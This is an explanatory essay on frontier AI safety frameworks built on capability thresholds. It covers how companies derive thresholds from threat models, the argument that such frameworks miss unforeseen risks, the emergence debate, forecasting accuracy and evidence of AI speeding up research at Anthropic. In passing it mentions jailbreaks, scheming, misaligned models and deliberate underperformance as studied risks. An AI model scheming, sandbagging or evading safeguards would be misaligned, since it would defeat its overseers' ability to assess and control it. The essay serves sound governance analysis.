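# The foresight problem in governing AI through predefined dangerous capability levels

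## How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a level of ability that an AI company describes in advance, promising to have stronger safeguards in place once one of its models reaches it. The promise applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and to large dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. A threshold framework is a company's published policy tying safeguards to such levels. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Lawmakers have since built on these policies. *Anthropic’s RSP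 v3.0*, by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, gives California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as examples.

A company could instead set its thresholds on harm, and tighten its safeguards once deaths or financial damage reach a set level. That is too late for the disasters these policies are meant to prevent, and a company that has released a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) cannot take them back. A threshold on the estimated probability of harm would let the company act before harm occurs, but that probability depends on who the attackers are, how good the defences are and what other models are available. The company controls almost none of this and can measure little of it. Before anyone outside has used the model, however, its engineers can measure capability by testing, for example, whether the model writes working attack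 code.

A drawback of capability thresholds is that capability is only a proxy for danger. A very capable model with good safeguards may do little harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accounts for this by defining a critical capability level (CCL) as a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. The company considers safeguards later, when it estimates the residual risk that remains after mitigations.

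### From an imagined harm to a test

Setting a capability threshold starts with a harm that somebody has imagined. Suppose a company's analysts worry that a criminal gang could poison a city's water through the treatment plant's computers. They write a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, the steps they would take, and the capabilities those steps require. The gang would have to find an unknown flaw in the plant's control software, write code to exploit it, get from the office network to the pumps, and keep the operators from noticing. The analysts conclude that most gangs would fail at the first two steps because they lack skilled people, and that a model could remove this obstacle by supplying the skill. So they define the threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in industrial software with little expert help. They then need a test, perhaps a copy of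 a plant's network, sealed off from the internet, with flaws the model has never seen.

In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its highest capability level for cyber attack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model met this level because, with suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human steering each step.

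Google DeepMind similarly says that it analyses "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm. It defines its critical capability levels (CCLs) as the smallest set of capabilities that would let a model do so. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, contains five CCLs.

| Critical capability level | What reaching it means | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
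| CBRN uplift level 1 (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough, in reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation level 1 (provisional) | The model can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same scale of added harm | 2+ |
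| ML R&D acceleration level 1 (machine learning research and development) | Use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| ML R&D automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

"Uplift" means extra help compared with a world without generative AI. The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which higher numbers mean the weights are protected against stronger attackers. The CBRN level refers to reference scenarios, so whether a model has reached it depends partly on which scenarios the company has chosen. The acceleration level is unusual because a model reaches it only after its use has changed the pace of research. Google DeepMind explains this by saying that it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into such research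 than it does itself, so it can watch for signs of acceleration in its own progress. The company has also set tracked capability levels (TCLs) below some of these levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

### One model's way through the process

Suppose Google DeepMind trains a new model, M, that is unusually good at programming. The first stage, risk identification, is largely over before M exists. The company has considered a wide range of risks, using internal lists, its own experts and outside research. It has picked the domains where early research suggests significant or severe harm is most likely: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and ML R&D together with misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend). It has written scenarios and levels for each domain, and has committed to keep looking for further domains.

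Before M's first general release outside Google, the company carries out a critical capability assessment. Its core is a set of early-warning evaluations that target the scenarios from the threat models and show how close M is to each level. The testers give M supporting software and extra computing time because the people who later build on M are likely to do the same. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the threat models first in each misuse domain, then the assessment against the CCL.

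Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement as well as test scores. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked.

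Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold a little below each CCL. Models are assessed at intervals, and progress is fast enough that a model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the CCL before its next assessment. After an alert, the company has to work out how near the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. If it finds that the model is still far off and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but did not give attackers as much help as the CCL requires, and Google continued its mitigations in that domain, according to the model card as partly reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents.

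M turns out to have reached the cyber CCL, so the company applies two kinds of mitigation. Security mitigations protect M's weights from theft and tampering, because a thief could remove the safeguards added in training. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get from M. They may include further safety training, monitoring, identity checks, and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The framework has no fixed list of measures for each level. Google DeepMind says it cannot always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need, so it may choose the specific measures when a model reaches the level.

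Google DeepMind then assesses the residual risk. Red teams, who play the part of attackers, try to get round the safeguards. The company weighs their results along with the size of the release, the record of past misuse and the state of rival models. That last factor can loosen the standard. If another company's public model is just as capable as M and less well guarded, releasing M adds less danger, and Google DeepMind may count this in M's favour.

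Because M has reached a CCL, the company must add a safety case to the assessment. A safety case is an argument, open to scrutiny, that M's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Companies write these cases about their own products, and Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues warn in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken them. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes, and found substantive new concerns relevant to the argument's scope.

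Finally, M can be released to the public only if an internal governance body decides that the residual risk is acceptable. For a misuse level such as this one, the company requires adequate deployment mitigations only for external release. Employees can use M in the meantime, and its development can continue, provided that the weights are secure enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of the update, judged the update an improvement overall but found that the process still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

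### When a model reaches no level

Now suppose M had reached no level in any domain. The process would have stopped at the capability assessment. Google DeepMind considers the risk from such a model acceptable for further development and deployment, and requires neither a residual risk assessment nor a safety case. Its stated reason is that the model should lack "the capabilities required to substantially contribute to significant or severe risk scenarios".

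This inference is reasonable for the scenarios that the company has written. The tests measure what those scenarios require, so a low score is decent evidence that M cannot play its part in them, assuming the testers got M to perform at its best. But a low score is poor evidence about whether other scenarios exist, because nobody designed the tests to find that out. The dispute over threshold frameworks centers on two of the company's steps, deriving its levels from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then treating a model below every level as acceptable to develop and release.

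Some safeguards still apply to a model below every level. Google applies certain mitigations before a model reaches any level, where it thinks them appropriate, and it has separate practices for risks outside the framework. It reassesses later versions of a model if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgement. It also reviews the framework at least once a year and can add domains. But the acceptance rule requires only that a model be below every level.

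### The OpenAI and Anthropic policies

OpenAI's policy follows a similar plan, but Anthropic has moved away from it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three "tracked categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, at which it could open unprecedented ones. Less understood dangers, such as models that replicate on their own or deliberately underperform, go into research categories while the company develops threat models and tests for them. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI model host Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2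 System Card* (2026), published in November, still assesses models by tracked category and level. Anthropic's original policy, as GovAI recounts, paired capability levels with required mitigations and a commitment to pause if the company could not put them in place in time. A rewrite in February 2026 introduced published safety goals and Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risk from its models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective since July, has its notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. The policy still has thresholds, for example for novel biological and chemical weapons, but Anthropic now justifies its risk estimate separately for each threat model. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the sufficiency of its threat modelling as a claim that needs defending. Google DeepMind's acceptance rule also depends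 on sufficient threat modelling, but doesn't state that assumption.

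## The argument that thresholds miss unforeseen risks

The assumption that a company's threat modelling is good enough is the target of the foresight problem, the objection that a threshold framework responds only to risks its authors foresaw. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Companies derive their capability levels from routes to harm that they can foresee.
2. A framework's strong measures start only when a model reaches a level.
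3. Some substantial risk lies outside the foreseen routes.
4. Nothing else in place would catch that risk.
5. So passing every test does not show that a model is acceptably safe.

The argument implies that the people who approve a release don't know enough to call a model safe just because it falls below every dangerous capability level. The model may still be safe, and the levels may still be useful against the dangers they describe.

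### Failures that better foresight would not fix

A framework can also fail on a danger that its authors foresaw, because testers may underestimate the capability they are looking for. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt.

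A company may also set a level too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objects that Anthropic's argument about automated AI research overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. If that acceleration is dangerous, safeguards triggered only by full automation will come too late.

A company may also have a sound rule and not follow it, as in the lapse The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

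Software flaws, automated research and bioweapons had already been listed as risks. When a threshold for a listed risk fails, the remedies are to test harder, lower the threshold or enforce the rule, but none of these helps with a danger that has no threshold.

### The minefield

In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, described the foresight problem in detail in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They say a framework should manage the threats people concretely understand, offer ways to understand more, and account for the threats nobody concretely understands yet. They compare this to walking into a minefield, where people should avoid the mines they can detect and get better at detecting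 mines, but also have to avoid stepping on the ones they can't yet detect.

Collman and colleagues judge that most of the frameworks try to manage threats that people understand, and that some do a little to improve that understanding. They credit Anthropic and Google DeepMind with publishing research on how to detect misbehaviour in models. But they find that the frameworks largely lack provisions for threats that nobody yet understands. OpenAI's 2023 framework did promise to look for unknown categories of catastrophic risk and track them as they emerged. Collman and colleagues think this starts too late, because a threat can cause harm before anyone knows it exists, just as a scorpion can kill an explorer who doesn't know that scorpions exist.

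Soldiers can reduce the danger from mines that nobody can detect by walking in the tracks of a vehicle that has already crossed the field, or by keeping far enough apart that one explosion doesn't kill them all. Neither precaution requires knowing where the mines are.

The essay takes its examples from older industries. Oil companies distinguish "known" risks, which they have documented and either accepted or planned for, from "unknown" ones, which the organisation did not expect even if someone inside it did. They investigate accidents and near misses partly to turn unknown risks into known ones. Nuclear operators have enough redundant protection that a plant can often recover from several failures of a kind never seen before. The nuclear comparison is hard to apply to AI, though. Collman and colleagues attribute the safety of nuclear plants partly to a deep understanding of how they work,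 which nobody has of frontier models. They see this as a reason to stop, but a company could equally conclude that the nuclear standard is the wrong one for a young technology.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all replaced the versions of their policies that the essay reviewed, so some of its criticisms of particular clauses are out of date. The argument itself has to be tested against the current versions.

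### Are the levels drawn only from foreseen routes?

Google DeepMind says it sets its critical capability levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, which supports the claim that such levels are based on paths that developers foresee. The best objection is that some levels are broad enough to cover dangers nobody has identified.

The clearest case is Anthropic's level for automated AI research, which serves partly to warn of dangers that the company can't yet describe. One reason Anthropic gives for the level is that such research could speed up AI progress until all the other threats it lists, "and more", develop very quickly. When the company first added a threshold of this kind, in October 2024, it said that the capability might also give early warning of automated research in other fields.

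This threshold is very high, however. It is met only if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. A model well below this threshold could still do harm in some new way.

### Do strong measures wait for a level?

The twelve company policies that METR surveyed require new mitigations once a model reaches a capability threshold. Companies respond that they don't wait for a threshold before acting. Google DeepMind (2025) says that mitigations below its critical levels are part of its standard approach to developing models. In its current policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment even in cases its commitments don't cover.

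Anthropic has since acted on this. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause is good evidence that companies sometimes do more than their capability thresholds require.

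But the argument is about what a framework guarantees, and a voluntary pause isn't guaranteed. A guarantee matters most when a company is under commercial pressure to go ahead. A voluntary pause also depends on somebody senior being worried, and a danger that nobody has foreseen may give them no reason to worry until the model is already in use.

### Bottlenecks

Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can test only for capabilities they think to investigate. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, adds that several models could cause a catastrophe together even if each one is below the threshold. A defender of thresholds can accept both points and still dispute the claim that substantial risk lies outside the foreseen routes, by arguing that most disasters would require at least one of a few capabilities.

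The company's analysts might foresee the gang's plan to poison a city's water but not a similar attack on railway signals. The railway attackers would still need to find and exploit unknown flaws in industrial software, so the threshold written for the water attack would also cover a model that could help them crash trains. Companies seem to have had this in mind from early on. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI aimed for a minimal set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would require, and Google DeepMind still defines its levels as a minimal set of capabilities.

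This is probably the strongest defence of thresholds, and it works for any new route that depends on a listed capability. Collman and colleagues answer that a minimal set may not exist. They argue that a model might need only one of several abilities to develop an engineered pathogen, if that ability is sufficient: tacit knowledge of biology, the ability to learn new skills, or skill at long-term planning and delegation. A company that tested only for knowledge of biology would miss a model that could develop a pathogen through planning and delegation.

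The pathogen example is a weaker objection to levels that companies define by results, such as Google DeepMind's CBRN level. A model that helped people by planning well would also meet that definition, provided the testers gave it the whole task. A harm outside every listed domain is harder to catch, because testers have no such task to give the model.

Collman and colleagues also argue that capabilities tend to rise together. A model that has crossed a listed threshold may therefore have crossed an unlisted one too, and the company's measures against the listed danger may not cover the other. But the same correlation means that a model with a dangerous unlisted ability will probably reach some listed level at about the same time, so the company will at least be on its guard. How much this helps depends on the measures the company then takes. Protecting the weights keeps out thieves whatever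 they want the model for, but a filter for questions about pathogens does nothing about dangers outside biology.

It is also impossible to prove that an unforeseen route exists by pointing to one, because a route that someone has described is no longer unforeseen. But such an example isn't necessary. As long as nobody has shown that the risk outside the foreseen routes is small, passing the tests doesn't show that a model is safe.

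This weaker premise is much easier to defend, but it seems to prove too much. Nobody has shown that a new bridge design has no unforeseen flaws either, and people still build bridges. Collman and colleagues reply that even the worst bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, whereas leading AI developers themselves discuss human extinction. The argument's force therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be. Someone who expects AI accidents to be about as bad as industrial accidents can reasonably accept some unexamined risk and learn from experience, but someone who takes extinction seriously can't rely on learning afterwards.

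### The case for a short list

One response to the foresight problem would be to make frameworks cover far more ground. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) puts the case for keeping them narrow. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features:

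- The model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already provide.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, with many people hurt or tens of billions of dollars lost.
- There is a credible pathway to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible.

A framework can stop a release or a training run, and the Forum argues in part that no company can apply that much scrutiny to every way a general-purpose technology might do harm. Sorting risks by severity lets a company spend its effort in proportion. The Forum adds that different countries generally recognise these extreme risks, and that the risks suit methods from safety engineering, such as defined thresholds and tests of whether mitigations work. It also warns developers, who have little evidence to go on, against "becoming overly speculative".

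There are good reasons to keep the list of triggers short. A rule that can halt a release needs to refer to something people can measure, and a company that halted for every imaginable danger would never release anything. These reasons give much weaker support for accepting a model because it has set off none of the triggers. Requiring a credible pathway to harm excludes far-fetched risks, but it also excludes real ones whose pathway nobody has worked out.

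Meta's February 2025 framework had a strict version of this requirement. It covered a catastrophic outcome only if Meta could identify a causal pathway to it and define at least one scenario along that pathway that Meta could simulate. Collman and colleagues concede that a failed search for a pathway is some evidence that none exists. But they object that Meta excluded outcomes without an identified pathway altogether, when the failed search should only have lowered its estimate of the risk.

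### Other policies and later revisions

In response to worries about the narrow list, the Forum says that many developers also have comprehensive risk policies, and that the framework is an extra layer for the worst cases. Google DeepMind likewise says its framework complements Google's other responsibility and safety practices. If those practices would catch an unlisted risk, the argument about unforeseen risks fails.

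No threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers influence operations, but the company's Usage Policy did help with them. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms were already violating that policy when they used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathers the scattered rules against this into a single section, and draws on misuse the company had observed over the previous year.

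However, a usage policy sets rules for customers, so it can't restrain a thief who has stolen the weights or a model that acts on its own aims. Revising the policy in response to misuse is also reasonable only if the misuse is survivable. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on catastrophic risks, while its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts address other concerns. This leaves a gap, because an unlisted catastrophic risk has no threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy and is more severe than the concerns Anthropic assigns to the Usage Policy and societal impacts research.

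Companies also reply that they can revise their frameworks before a new risk becomes serious, and they do revise them often. The version history in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, about seven to nine months apart. Anthropic took 13 months to produce the second version of its policy, but has published five versions since February 2026.

Some of these revisions have filled gaps. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had no level for manipulation, and the current one has a provisional level. But people had been discussing the danger of manipulation for some time, and a company can add a risk only after somebody has noticed it. Many of the other changes had nothing to do with new dangers. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request external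 reviews.

Revisions can also loosen a framework. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi argues that Anthropic's move to version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on.

Revision is a sufficient answer only if the warning comes early enough for the company to notice it, agree on a change and put safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum gives a reason to doubt this when it explains why speed and irreversibility matter. It says that such risks typically lack adequate warning signs and that developers may not have time to react. That is a good reason to prepare in advance for the risks on the list, but also a reason not to count on a later revision to address those missing from it.

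The Forum says some developers seek earlier warning by studying how people use their models after release or by consulting experts from fields outside the current list. This work weakens the claim that nothing else would catch an unlisted risk. But the Forum attributes it only to "some" developers, and studying a model's use after release can't prevent harm during training or soon after release.

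### A promise that Anthropic dropped

The argument would be much weaker if a company could show that the risks it wasn't evaluating were small. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, required the company to map the most likely and consequential threat models for each capability threshold and to "make a compelling case" that no threat model it had left unevaluated carried substantial risk.

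Collman and colleagues say that highly persuasive AI is an obvious counter-example. In the same policy, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of such models but left them out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the capability well enough. They say Anthropic could have justified the omission by arguing that the risk was low, but not by citing its own lack of understanding. The example shows that Anthropic hadn't made the case it had promised to make, even for a danger it had already named, though it doesn't prove that persuasion is a substantial risk. Making that case for a danger Anthropic hadn't thought of would be harder still.

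Collman and colleagues also notice a gap in the wording of Anthropic's promise that no single unevaluated threat model would carry substantial risk. The risk from all of them together could still be large. If there were a hundred such threat models, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of leading to catastrophe, each risk could be considered insubstantial, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%. They therefore want the case to cover the whole set, with a numerical estimate that includes risks nobody has thought of.

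The current policy no longer contains the promise. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, requires each of Anthropic's Risk Reports to state the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. It also requires an overall risk assessment, in which Anthropic could discuss unlisted risks, but it doesn't require any argument that the omitted threat models are unimportant. Anthropic probably dropped the promise in the February 2026 rewrite, since the only revision between March 2025 and the rewrite just narrowed a security standard.

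It can be reasonable to drop a promise that nobody knows how to keep. GovAI, discussing the rewrite as a whole, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But without the promise, readers of the policy can no longer hold Anthropic to an argument that its list is good enough.

A narrower version of the promise remains in practice in the August 2026 Risk Report, which claims that its threat modelling for misalignment is sufficient. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis posted on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that Anthropic describes eight pathways by which a misaligned model could cause harm, and needs a separate argument that the risk from any other pathway is low. The analysis finds that argument unsatisfying.

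## Unexpected capabilities and how well they have been predicted

Any argument that a list of dangers is long enough depends partly on how well people can predict what AI models will be able to do. Predictions can fail because a model reaches a listed capability earlier than people expected, or because it turns out to have a kind of capability that nobody had listed.

Suppose a company has set a threshold for finding unknown flaws in industrial software and expects no model to reach it before 2029. If a model reaches it in 2027, the company may not have its safeguards ready, but it has a test for the capability and a rule about what to do next, so it can still catch the problem. If the same model is also good at something dangerous that nobody had listed, the company has no test or rule for it. The framework also doesn't cover some harms that need no new capability.

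### The debate over "emergent" abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues wrote that developers could predict fairly well how a larger model would do at its basic training task, which for a language model is to guess the next piece of text. But developers could not predict which particular skills would come with the improvement. Ganguli and colleagues thought this made the consequences of releasing a model hard to anticipate.

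Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. Such jumps would be a problem for a company that relies on thresholds, because tests of one model might not reveal anything about what the next could do.

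Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes them blaming "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics", such as scores that give no credit for a partly correct answer.

In a hypothetical ten-step task, a model scores a point only if it gets every step right. If mistakes on different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰. Six models of increasing size might then perform as follows.

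| Model | Chance of getting a single step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 6 | 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy on single steps rises by about ten percentage points from each model to the next. On the full task, the first three models seem to perform almost equally badly, and the sixth seems to have suddenly learnt the skill. Researchers who scored the single steps would have foreseen the improvement.

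*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports how nineteen models scored on a Korean reasoning test. Scores stayed near zero until training had used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, then rose sharply. The researchers fitted a regression to all but the five best models and used it to predict how those five would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step and failed only at the last, which in one part of the test was a simple division. Models don't usually learn simple division suddenly, so the researchers suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

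However, the choice of score doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues rescored two multiple-choice tests with measures that change smoothly, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Performance still rose sharply only after the model's error at predicting text had fallen below a certain point. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others.

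Work from 2026 has not settled whether capabilities appear suddenly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with a sudden transition, but they come from too narrow a range of models to be conclusive. In October, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested.

For dangerous capabilities, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. If poisoning a water supply takes ten steps, a gang that completes only nine does not poison anyone. So even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the cause of the jumps, a dangerous capability can still appear abruptly. Their explanation suggests that companies can anticipate this by scoring the steps separately and tracking improvement, but a company can do this only for a task it has already thought of. Both sides of the debate studied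 tasks already included in tests, so their evidence is mainly about surprises in when capabilities appear.

### How forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

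| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world got, so they were not underestimating technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

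The institute's study of biological risk is more relevant to threshold frameworks. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if models reached certain capabilities. The median expert gave an annual risk of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

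Most participants expected models to reach that standard only after 2030. But *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested OpenAI's o3 model with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that it had already done so by April 2025. Only the timing surprised the experts, since their questionnaire had described the capability and a test to measure it.

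Such an error can still do harm. The same experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added danger. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. A company that expects the capability in the 2030s may not have these safeguards ready in 2025.

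Forecasters have also overestimated how well novices would perform with help from language models. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the language models of summer 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. For the group with language models, the median forecast was 27%. Only 5.2% succeeded, slightly fewer than the 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Virologists were the least accurate forecasters, with a median forecast of 40%.

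These forecasters underestimated how well models would do on tests and overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory. This is a problem for levels defined by practical help, such as Google DeepMind's for CBRN weapons, because a model may do well on a written biology test years earlier than forecast without helping a novice much in the laboratory. However, the trial is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, and the forecasters expected success rates to rise in later years.

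All of these studies score answers to questions written beforehand, so they could not have recorded a kind of capability that nobody had thought to ask about. A fairer check is to take the large surprises of a later year and see whether anyone had named those capabilities in advance. The two that stood out in 2026 were the speed of AI research at Anthropic and the AI proofs of famous conjectures.

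### Faster AI research at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

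The public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on that scale had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

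The estimate is somewhat uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble messier work. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

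Doubling the overall pace of progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

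Efficiency gains depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour. To get two to three times the output from the same experimental computing power, a company would need four to nine times the labour. Later discoveries are also harder than early ones, which leads Cotra to a rough figure of ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

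If this is even roughly right, a threshold set at a doubled pace of progress would give a late warning, because AI has to multiply researchers' labour several times over before the pace doubles. A company that tracked only the pace would miss much of the change as it happened.

The result surprised professional AI forecasters. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published new forecasts less than three months earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress. Even the group's most aggressive model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also found the speed-up much greater than expected.

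Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised, and points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. It is still unclear how wrong Greenblatt was, since METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3.

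This kind of development had been anticipated. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked its expert panel about AI-driven AI research, as its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recounts, and Anthropic had a threshold for it. The threshold also partly served its purpose. Cotra judged from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it, and on 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

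The early arrival strained the framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Late findings also matter more as progress speeds up. At twice the old pace, a four-month delay allows as much progress as an eight-month delay did before.

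### Proofs of famous conjectures

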